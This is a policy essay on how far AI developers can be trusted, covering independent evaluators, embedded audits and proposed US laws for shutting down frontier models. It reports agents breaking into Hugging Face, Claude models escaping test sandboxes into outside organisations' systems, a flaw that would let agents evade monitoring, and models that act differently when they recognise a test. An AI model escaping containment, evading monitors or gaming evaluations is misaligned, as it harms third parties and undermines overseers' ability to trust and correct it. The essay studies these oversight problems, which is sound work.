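| xAI | F | D | D | F | D |

The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-, while DeepSeek and France's Mistral failed. The institute found that the public messages from leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI were more reassuring than their companies' conduct justified.

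The grades have some of the same weaknesses as the earlier scores. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful, so a dishonest company could get a better grade than it deserves. A company can also lose credit without being any less safe, because the indicators include whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence and whether it answered the institute's own survey. The evidence stops at 3 June 2026, before the most serious incidents of the year became public.

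### The pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the company's rules for developing more dangerous models. In earlier versions, Anthropic pledged to pause development if it did not have adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) gives the company's aim in its title.

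There is a reasonable argument for the change. If the most careful developer stops and the others continue, the world gets the same dangerous models slightly later, from companies that take less care. The careful developer also loses the money and influence it could have used to make the others safer.

However, a pledge to pause matters most when rivals are close, because that is when a company is most tempted to continue. Under the new condition, the pledge applies only when Anthropic would lose least by pausing. The old pledge was a credible signal because it committed Anthropic to a larger sacrifice, and an official who had trusted the company more because of it should have withdrawn some of that trust in February. Anthropic did at least change its published policy openly before any pause was due, which is better evidence of honesty than quietly breaking the pledge would have been.

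The Future of Life Institute reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or cancelled pledges to pause unilaterally, and one reviewer complained of a "moving goalpost". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments built a lasting alternative.

By July, Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. All three said that well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, would have to stop at the same time, on terms everyone could verify. None offered to go first, and the proposals did not define what would start or end a pause, so these statements commit the companies to very little.

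### What the 2026 incidents revealed

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while the company was testing their hacking skills. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude models had got out of supposedly sealed test environments and into the systems of three outside organisations. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes both incidents. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had also gone beyond the intended limits of tests run by two outside partners.

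| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July, from Hugging Face |
| Claude models enter three organisations' systems | From April | By 30 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI's models exceed the limits of two partners' tests | Before 4 August | By 4 August | 4 August |

The Hugging Face dates come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident and Fortune's coverage, and the Claude dates come from Anadolu Agency's report of Anthropic's disclosure.

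The Hugging Face case raises more doubt about OpenAI's competence than about its honesty. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI did not work out that its own agents were probably responsible until a week after the attack ended, four days after the victim had announced it. The delay is no evidence that OpenAI lied, since it couldn't report what it had not noticed. But it weakens OpenAI's other assurances, because even sincere statements are unreliable if the company does not know what its agents are doing.

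Anthropic's case is harder to judge. Its breaches went back to April, so the public learned of some of them more than three months after they happened. Anthropic supervised its tests badly if it noticed the breaches only in July, and was not fully candid if it noticed them in April and waited. The dates on which it discovered each breach and told the organisation concerned would settle this.

Anthropic made its announcement two weeks after Hugging Face's. It may have checked its own records more carefully after seeing a rival's failure. It may also have thought that hiding the breaches had become riskier because outsiders were now more likely to find them.

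In the August case, the outside partners found the problem, but OpenAI blamed it partly on their test configurations and controls and partly on its models' growing abilities. All three incidents happened during tests of hacking ability, so careless testing can itself do harm.

The Hugging Face case led to more admissions. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* mentions one about the hacking of an Australian government website.

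### Investigators who can demand documents

On 30 September an official confirmed to Reuters that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. Unlike invited evaluators, the FTC can compel a company to hand over documents. But it has to build its case on consumer-protection or competition law, and it usually keeps what it collects confidential while it investigates. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, which negotiates with the same companies over the Accord.

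In November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. According to ITPro, he alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". If he is right, the incidents that had made headlines were a small part of the total. But 80 is the plaintiff's count, and it could include minor slips as well as break-ins. The lawsuit may show how serious the incidents were, because the state can ask the court to make OpenAI produce its records.

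State attorneys general can also put pressure on OpenAI through the commitments they obtained, when the company restructured, about how it would make safety and security decisions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors those commitments, argues that they cover the kind of choices that led to the Hugging Face attack, such as whether to supervise an untested model and how soon to resume testing it. It considers the nonprofit that still controls OpenAI's safety decisions accountable for the incident.

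### Government testing before release

Developers can also let outsiders check a model before anything goes wrong, as they do under their voluntary agreements with CAISI and UK AISI.

To test a model properly, government testers need access to it before release, to a version with reduced safeguards, and to the safeguards themselves. They can then measure what the model can do and how hard its safeguards are to bypass. They can also compare the results with classified information about attackers, which private testers do not have. But a test of the finished model does not show how the company uses it internally or whether staff follow the company's safety rules.

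Taxpayers fund the two institutes, so the testers do not depend on a developer for their salaries. Anthropic has promised computing power and technical staff to help with US testing. That is useful to an agency as small as CAISI, but the company would be supplying some of the resources used to test it.

The public often has to take the results on trust. In June, for example, customers and foreign governments learned CAISI's view of Fable 5's safeguards from Anthropic and could not tell whether CAISI had added any reservations.

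### Published tests by independent groups

A published test lets readers see the method as well as the result. UK AISI's results on Mythos Preview, for example, let outsiders check Anthropic's warning without relying on the company. OpenAI also wants such tests for its own purposes, and wrote in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that they protect against blind spots.

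The tester still depends on the developer for access. When METR (2026) examined GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI provided the final model, a version without its usual restrictions, and the model's raw reasoning, which is the text it writes while working on a problem. METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post before publication. METR disclosed this at the top of the post, so readers could read it with caution, but they could not know whether OpenAI had asked METR to remove anything.

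Tests also measure a model in particular conditions. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make results informative outside the test setting. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said the problem gets worse when researchers test many agents working together instead of a single model, because more things can vary. The Hugging Face attack involved hundreds of agents, so a test of one agent might not have predicted it.

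### Outside investigations after an incident

After the attack, OpenAI let two METR staff members and a Redwood researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, investigate. It first gave them two days on site, then invited them back twice, for six days in total. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents because there was so much material. The investigators warned that these agents had much worse judgement than human researchers, and Greenblatt wrote that their output was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details.

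An investigation of this kind needs access to the agents' logs and the staff who ran the test, as well as information about the conditions under which the models were trained. It can establish what happened and correct a convenient but inaccurate account. Early accounts suggested that the agents had been trying to cheat on the test, but METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how its scoring worked, not to steal the answers. However, the investigators had only six days and unreliable assistants, so they could not rule out that they had missed something important. They also could not establish how often similar things happened in tests that nobody asked them to examine.

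METR and Redwood also tested the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from each group could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to avoid monitoring for hundreds of their actions, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive details. OpenAI told the two groups that it had fixed every weakness affecting its working safeguards, but they had not checked the fixes.

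The exercise worked as a test, because outsiders found flaws and the company acted on them. It was less useful as public verification, because readers still have to trust OpenAI's account of the repairs, and the researchers had agreed not to reveal where the company had redacted their summary.

### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside researcher who works inside a developer for weeks or months with access similar to an employee's. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to admit such evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. These researchers can watch a model develop, see how staff respond to warning signs and ask about things missing from the company's reports.

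By 15 October, six METR employees had office space and company computers at Anthropic, with roughly the same access as its own risk-assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged documents and the design of the models remained off limits. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can demand narrow redactions, and that METR may publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted material. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking considerable control over what reviewers published.

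Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, was reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needed the company's approval to publish.

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, sets out the terms for each of the four groups.

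| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six people for four months, with access only to approved staff |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | Covers that run only; a broader check of OpenAI's monitoring still needs agreement |
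| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, and no publication of results on models used only internally |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's terms with OpenAI illustrate the compromise. OpenAI may redact confidential information but may not remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish information from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm, Apollo can say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential. It lets readers tell a clean result from a question Apollo could not examine.

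Many safety researchers said OpenAI's new safety programme fell short of Altman's promise of "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments, which it expects to deepen. It added that assessors can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list.

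The critics are right about the promise, because a six-week visit without access to colleagues' messages isn't much like being an employee. But the programme gives assessors much more access than METR received for its June test of GPT-5.6 Sol, as they can now see training data, earlier versions of models and records from OpenAI's monitoring systems. The most important gap, which thezvi identifies, is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which is what an official relying on the company's promises most needs to know.

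Employees may also be reluctant to help the evaluators. In the autumn, OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on safety, saying they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation. Balesni described a climate of fear, which OpenAI disputed. Even if the dismissals were justified, OpenAI's remaining staff now have reason to be careful about what they tell an evaluator.

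### External auditors

An evaluator mostly examines a model, while an auditor examines whether the company's controls exist and work. An auditor needs the company's written rules, its records of what staff did and the freedom to interview them. The auditor can use a sample of this evidence to establish whether the company followed its own policy, but not whether the policy is good enough. A sample can also miss the one case in which somebody ignored the rules.

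The company being audited usually pays the auditor. In September, Anthropic chose the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, and Anthropic will fund it directly. Accenture and Anthropic already had a joint business group, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. Finding serious faults could therefore damage a much larger business relationship. Tom's Guide reports that a group of evaluators published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Anthropic was also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

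Nonprofits avoid that conflict but may lack the money to do the job. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that "the problem, as always, is money". One answer would be a levy on developers, paid into a fund they don't control. New York already pays for its new AI office in a similar way.

In early December the promised system was only partly in place. METR was working inside Anthropic, and Faculty's role was at an early stage. OpenAI had four short pilots, which it also presented as supporting its Accord commitments. According to CNA, the Accord required companies to hire their auditors a month before their minimum standards for internal controls were due. The auditors would therefore have no agreed minimum to audit against at first.

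### Whether verification removes the need for trust

The earlier calculation showed that a good independent test can make a developer's honesty almost irrelevant to a decision, but it assumed that the evaluator was honest and skilled. Officials who rely on an evaluator have to trust it on both counts, yet developers choose their evaluators and decide whether to invite them back. An evaluator that wants to return has some reason to be lenient, even if the developer never asks it to be.

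Moving trust from the developer to the evaluator is still an improvement. An evaluator earns nothing from sales of the model, and its reputation suffers if it approves something dangerous. Officials can also compare several evaluators, provided they get similar access. Mother Jones objected that OpenAI had given its four assessors very different terms, which makes such a comparison difficult. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.)

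Adding evaluators does not solve the problem of rare failures, which testers need thousands of trials to find. It also does not help if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a November 2025 talk by Marius Hobbhahn, reported that signs of this recognition had risen from 1–2% with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% with some experimental models. Covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers suppressed this recognition and fell when they induced it. Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which does this kind of testing and benefits if people take the problem seriously, but developers report the problem too. OpenAI says its newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers, according to an article in The Decoder summarised by AIAIAI.FYI's news digest *AI safety*.

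A made-up example shows why the trend matters. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of ordinary runs but never in a test it recognises. If it recognises 20% of tests, it will misbehave in 4% of them, and a tester who runs 100 tests has only about a 2% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If it recognises 90% of tests, it will misbehave in 0.5% of them, and the tester has about a 61% chance of seeing nothing wrong, even though the model is just as dangerous as in the first case.

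Apollo Research argues that outsiders should study the whole training process as well as the finished model, including earlier versions, the behaviour that training rewarded and the developer's response to warning signs. Evaluators can also check a model's written reasoning for mentions of being tested, but this works only if the reasoning includes what affects the model's behaviour. Some of the experts who graded companies for the Future of Life Institute were sceptical of relying on such methods, because "detection is not prevention".

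Evaluators could also look at what models do in ordinary work inside the company, where there is no test to recognise. Apollo plans to do this at OpenAI. Evaluators would have to see internal logs and talk freely to the staff who use the models, which is the access developers have been most reluctant to give. They will need more of it as models get better at recognising tests.

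## Official discretion or rules set by law

Tests and audits give officials better evidence, but someone still has to decide whether a model stays on sale. In June 2026 Commerce Secretary Lutnick had wide discretion in making that decision because no fixed standard bound him. Rozenshtein called the result a "standardless export letter". Days before the letter arrived, Dario Amodei had argued in an essay that the government should be able to block a frontier model if a third-party assessment found unacceptable risks. He also wanted "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

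On 23 July, members of the U.S. House introduced two bills that would write such a power into law. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), by Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown after a serious incident.

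### The case for discretion

The argument for leaving officials free to decide has four premises:

1. Severe risks can appear within days.
2. Legislatures are too slow to deal with them.
3. Officials have information that others lack.
4. Officials will use their freedom fairly.

Events in 2026 moved quickly. Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards within three days of its release, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face over three days in July. But OpenAI did not realise its agents were responsible until a week after the attack ended, so more discretion would not have helped officials stop it. A law can also let officials act immediately and justify themselves afterwards. Under the FRONTIER Act, an emergency order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it.

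Supporters of discretion can reply that Congress cannot foresee every danger. The FRONTIER Act covers help with weapons, certain crimes that a model commits without human oversight, and models that escape control. The bill probably would not cover a model that crashed the stock market through lawful but foolish trades, especially since it does not count a drop in share values as property damage.

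Congress was slow. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. States were faster, and Illinois enacted a frontier AI law in July. But in February the White House told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a Republican's frontier AI bill, which had cleared a state House committee without dissent. The bill then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The administration's claim that a lack of legislation forces it to improvise is weaker because it helped to defeat this bill.

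Officials sometimes know more than anyone else. They reportedly suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, which an outside researcher could not have checked. But the report that led to the June order came from Amazon, not an intelligence agency, and Anthropic had read it. Even when evidence is secret, officials do not need unlimited discretion, because they can show it to people with security clearance. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary send Congress a classified annex. At a hearing, however, the developer would be entitled to "all information on which the Secretary relied". The bill makes no explicit exception for classified material, so officials might have to choose between exposing a source and leaving out their best evidence.

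The premise that officials will be fair has the least support. The administration did restrict both leading developers within two weeks, so it did not act only against a company it disliked. But Anthropic received a binding order with no stated reasons, while OpenAI received a request and a phone call. A person familiar with the administration's thinking suggested that an "attitude fix" might settle the dispute with Anthropic. A company's attitude may help predict whether it will repair its safeguards, but officials have no consistent way to compare the attitudes of two companies.

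### The case for fixed rules

A fixed rule lets a company work out its legal position before it invests. A developer can count the operations used in training to learn whether it has crossed the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10²⁶. By contrast, developers had no published standard from which to predict that a bypass like Amazon's would take a model off the market. Fixed rules also help customers, since a hospital that builds software on a model needs some idea of what could make the model unavailable.

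Rules can narrow officials' discretion but not eliminate it. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary would still have to judge whether a risk was "foreseeable and material", and the act does not attach a probability to either word.

Rules may also encourage companies to report problems. In the earlier example, where a hidden weakness had a 10% chance of exposure, hiding it cost a developer $10 million less on average than reporting it. The FRONTIER Act would allow a fine of up to $1 million for each day that a developer failed to report a critical safety incident. At the maximum fine and the same chance of exposure, hiding an incident for more than 100 days would add over $10 million to the expected loss, making reporting cheaper.

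The FRONTIER Act does not promise lenient treatment to a company that reports an incident. It limits which officials can read the report, but the secretary could still use it as grounds for a suspension. The Act also requires reports only of critical safety incidents, which it defines as unauthorised access to a model's weights, actual catastrophic harm, loss of control, or certain deception by the model. A developer that discovered a jailbreak like the one in June would not have to report it.

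A written standard makes unequal treatment easier to detect. If officials suspend one model and not another, a court can compare their reasons with the standard.

### Why rules can fail

A rule based on computing power will become outdated if developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less of it. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise the 10²⁶ threshold but not lower it, so they could exempt models that turned out to be harmless but could not cover dangerous ones below the threshold. The AI Kill Switch Act is more flexible because the homeland security secretary would have to update its definitions every year.

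Rules also take time to put into practice. If Congress had passed the FRONTIER Act at the end of December 2026, the Commerce Department would have had until late June 2027 to write rules for licensing independent verification organisations, the outside bodies that would assess the largest developers. Even if the department had licensed one on the day its rules were due, those developers would have had until mid-2028 to hire it. A leading developer would have released about ten more frontier models by then, at the pace of early 2026.

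That delay is a serious problem for routine oversight but not for emergencies, because Congress could make an emergency power available immediately and let the slower rules follow.

### Favouritism

Favouritism means treating a company better or worse for reasons unrelated to the risk its model poses. It can occur without lobbying, since an official may like one chief executive and resent another. The best evidence would be that officials treated two models with similar test results and safeguards differently and could not explain why. Messages showing that officials had discussed a company's politics before restricting it would also be strong evidence.

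OpenAI and the administration reportedly considered GPT-5.6 Sol on par with Mythos, yet the government treated OpenAI more gently than Anthropic. This may be because OpenAI had already planned a limited release. Judge Lin found that officials had punished Anthropic for its opinions in the Pentagon dispute, but the appeals court in Washington disagreed about the designation it reviewed.

Trump's dealings with the chip maker Nvidia show how personal such relationships can become. Jensen Huang resigned as its chief executive on 12 November during a national security scandal. Lau and colleagues report that the board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump had lobbied it directly. Companies can reasonably suspect that Trump's personal support has commercial value, although this does not show that he favours any developer's models. Democrats who will lead congressional committees from January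 have promised to investigate ties between the White House and industry, and could use subpoenas to obtain evidence that reporters cannot get.

To address decisions made company by company, Rep. Lori Trahan would require officials to follow the same procedure each time. Every order would have to state its basis, the restrictions and the conditions for lifting them, according to her office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Officials could not use any other power to restrict a frontier model over an imminent catastrophic risk.

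This would give Amodei only part of what he wanted. An independent verification organisation that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the commerce secretary within 72 hours, but the secretary could also act without any third-party assessment. The secretary would have to consult a new under secretary for AI security, another member of the president's administration, but could overrule that official.

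Enforcement could also allow favouritism. A state attorney general could sue a developer for breaking the FRONTIER Act's reporting rules, but a later federal lawsuit over the same violations would suspend the state's case. A friendly administration could therefore halt a state's case against a favoured company by suing the company itself, then settle for very little. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* described a similar federal override in the draft that came before the bill.

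### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator puts the interests of the industry it oversees, or of that industry's largest companies, ahead of the public's. Unlike favouritism, it can happen under a rule that officials apply to every company equally. For example, requiring every company to pay for a $50 million audit would keep most start-ups out of the market.

Sacks accused Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture by frightening people to get rules that suited it. A company's support for a rule is weak evidence of this, because companies may also support good rules. Better evidence would be a provision that burdened the company's rivals without reducing risk, together with records showing that the company had asked for it.

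The FRONTIER Act does not fit Sacks's theory well, because its main duties would put the heaviest burden on the companies he suspected of wanting it. Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need continuous outside assessment. Annual audits would start at $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in spending. A start-up below those levels would mostly have to publish reports on its frontier models and disclose serious incidents.

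Its limits on state law deserve more suspicion, because the largest developers would gain most from them. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed an earlier draft's three-year freeze on state AI laws. They warned that the technology industry would use the freeze in court to get state protections struck down. Still, a company could want one national standard simply because complying with 50 different ones is expensive.

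Discretion does not seem to prevent capture either. Trump cancelled his May signing after phone calls from Musk and Zuckerberg. Persuading one president can be easier than persuading a majority in both houses of Congress, and it leaves fewer public records.

### Five proposals compared

Some legislators want more than an emergency power. Representative Pramila Jayapal would require AI companies to obtain charters, much as national banks do. Executives would certify their companies' safety every quarter under penalty of perjury, and federal inspectors could order a shutdown. The plan would also separate AI developers from companies that own the computing infrastructure, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). The plan does not define "AI company", so a small business that adapts someone else's model might need a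 charter. This requirement could protect established developers from competition even while the plan broke up some of their parent companies.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department wrote safety rules. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that they would also ban systems with certain "precursor characteristics", including the ability to deceive people or to help design weapons of mass destruction. Existing models can deceive people in some tests, so the ban's effect would depend heavily on how the department measured that ability.

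Illinois chose a lighter approach in SB 315, which relies mainly on disclosure and audits rather than power over releases. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the third state law of its kind and the first to require annual independent audits. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) notes that it also protects employees who report safety concerns.

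| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Jayapal's charter framework | Sanders and Casar bill | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Imminent catastrophic risk | A serious incident that has already happened outside testing | Running an AI company or releasing a high-risk system | Developing advanced AI | Training frontier models with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Standard of evidence | Preliminary determination at first, then a written finding with facts and reasons | Determination that the incident occurred | Company shows safety in government tests | Department approves plans and deployment under rules it has yet to write | Outside audit of compliance |
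| Who decides | Commerce secretary | Homeland security secretary | Congress charters companies worth $1 billion or more; a new authority charters the rest | New Department of Artificial Intelligence | State attorney general and emergency agency enforce the duties |
| Time limit | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days | None for shutdown orders | Charters last 10 years; no stated limit on shutdowns | Pause lasts until the department issues rules | Incident reports due in 72 hours, or 24 if lives are at risk |
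| Appeal | Commerce Department hearing; court review of final orders | Petition within 48 hours; federal appeals court within 60 days | Not specified in published accounts | Not specified in published accounts | No shutdown order to appeal |
| Effect on state law | Bars new state duties on transparency, audits and incident reports | Shields companies' submissions from state open-records laws | Allows stricter state laws | Not specified in published accounts | Is itself a state law |

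The deadlines for incident reports come from Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026), and the revenue threshold and enforcement arrangements come from McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*.

At the start of December, only one of the five, SB 315, had become law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but developers have until 2028 to comply with its audit requirement. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the similar laws in California, New York and Illinois already amount to a national standard in practice, because developers sell the same models everywhere.

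The FRONTIER Act could undo part of that standard. Its original text bars states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" in the three areas. Trahan's July summary names all three state laws as targets, although the word "new" could be read to spare existing laws. On 19 November she proposed keeping state laws that protect the public more than the federal one does. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported a week later that she had not published a revised bill. If she does, someone will have to decide which state laws count as more protective.

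The AI Kill Switch Act was still in the Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected caucus chair on 18 November, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended on 3 January. Obernolte also hoped to pass his AI bill by then, according to *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti. The bill described there would spend $100 million a year on CAISI, which the FRONTIER Act would not do, so Obernolte may have meant a broader proposal.

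Jayapal had published only a framework, and Sanders and Casar's bill had no number when they announced it in September. Bills that do not pass by 3 January lapse, and their sponsors must reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both houses, but Trump can veto what they pass. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) identifies openings for bipartisan bills but describes their scope and timing as uncertain.

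### June 2026 under the FRONTIER Act

If the FRONTIER Act had been fully in force when Jassy called Bessent on 11 June, Lutnick would have needed at least a preliminary determination that Fable 5 posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This means a present or impending risk that the model would materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

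Amazon's report alone would hardly have supported that, since it described known and planted flaws and one demonstration of an exploit. Officials could have argued that the same wording would unlock far more dangerous work, but they would have had to do so in writing. If Anthropic was large enough to need a verification organisation, the Under Secretary could also have ordered an independent assessment. That would have provided a neutral reader, which the June dispute lacked.

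The FRONTIER Act does not settle how Anthropic's comparison with other models would count. Under one provision, help with a cyber weapon matters only if it is "not publicly available", and Anthropic could rely on this because anyone could buy access to GPT-5.5. But officials could rely on a separate exemption for public information, which applies only if the information is available from a source other than a foundation model.

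If Lutnick had made the determination, he could still have shut Fable 5 down that Friday. He would normally have had to give Anthropic notice, a hearing and a chance to fix the problem first. But the FRONTIER Act sets no minimum period for this, so officials might have claimed that 90 minutes was enough. He could also have skipped the notice by explaining in writing why the danger was too urgent for it.

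An order on 12 June would have led to these deadlines:

- 15 June: Lutnick sends Congress the order and its preliminary basis.
- 22 June: Anthropic's last day to request a hearing.
- 26 June: Lutnick decides on lifting the order, if Anthropic applied on the first day.
- 12 July: Lutnick decides the hearing, if Anthropic requested it on the first day.
- 27 July: The order expires, if it has not already done so.

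The shutdown might therefore have lasted just as long. The main difference is that Anthropic would have known the reasons for the order and what it had to do to get it lifted. The four House members who sent Lutnick questions on 18 June would already have had some of the answers. The public would have had to wait longer, because Commerce does not have to publish a provisional order. If Lutnick had lifted the order early, he would have had to publish his reasons, though he could have removed sensitive details. If he had let it expire, he would not have had to publish anything.

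Anthropic and its customers would also have had less access to the courts at first. Until Lutnick issued a final order, judges could have heard only constitutional claims, not Legion LegalTech's argument that he had exceeded his statutory powers.

Mythos 5 would probably have stayed online for its vetted users unless officials had separate evidence against it, which suspected Chinese access might have provided. The order would have had to describe the circumstances that made each model dangerous, and Amazon's method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards was weak evidence about the risk from a model with fewer safeguards.

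It is unclear whether officials could have avoided the procedure by sending the same export-control letter. A clause in the FRONTIER Act would make the Act the only way to restrict a model if imminent catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the reason. Lutnick could have said that his reason was possible diversion to foreign military intelligence, and a court would then have had to decide whether that was true. The same clause covers "any action" with the purpose or effect of limiting a model, so OpenAI might have been able to challenge his phone call to Altman later that month.

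### June 2026 under the AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu and Moran cited the events of 12 June when they announced their bill, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*. But the bill probably would not have applied to those events. It would let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown only if a covered incident "has occurred" outside red-teaming or other structured testing. Amazon's researchers found the bypass while testing Fable 5, and nobody had reported that it caused any deaths or damage.

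Officials might have pointed to the suspected Chinese access to Mythos, but the bill defines loss of control as a model pursuing an unintended goal, which is different from a person misusing a model. The bill does not make clear whether a jailbroken model counts, since it may act against its developer's instructions while obeying its user.

The revenue test in the AI Kill Switch Act could also exclude new models, because a covered company must have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. Fable 5 was three days old. If each model counts as a separate technology, the Act would not have covered it and would miss most frontier models when they are newest. If "technology" means the whole Claude family, Anthropic could have been covered.

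Suppose the secretary had found a way to apply the bill and ordered a shutdown at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. Anthropic could have asked for reconsideration within 48 hours, but its models would have stayed offline. The secretary would have had five days to respond, and silence would have counted as a refusal. Anthropic could have gone to the federal appeals court in Washington immediately, whereas under the FRONTIER Act it would have had to wait for a final order. However, the order would have had no expiry date, and the secretary would not have had to say what Anthropic must do to end it.

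Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the secretary would have had to keep the order proportionate to the incident. Anthropic would also have had to maintain the ability to suspend particular accounts and patterns of use, which might have allowed officials to block Amazon's technique and leave Fable 5 running. But the act does not limit the government's other powers, so Lutnick could have ignored it and sent Anthropic the same export-control letter.
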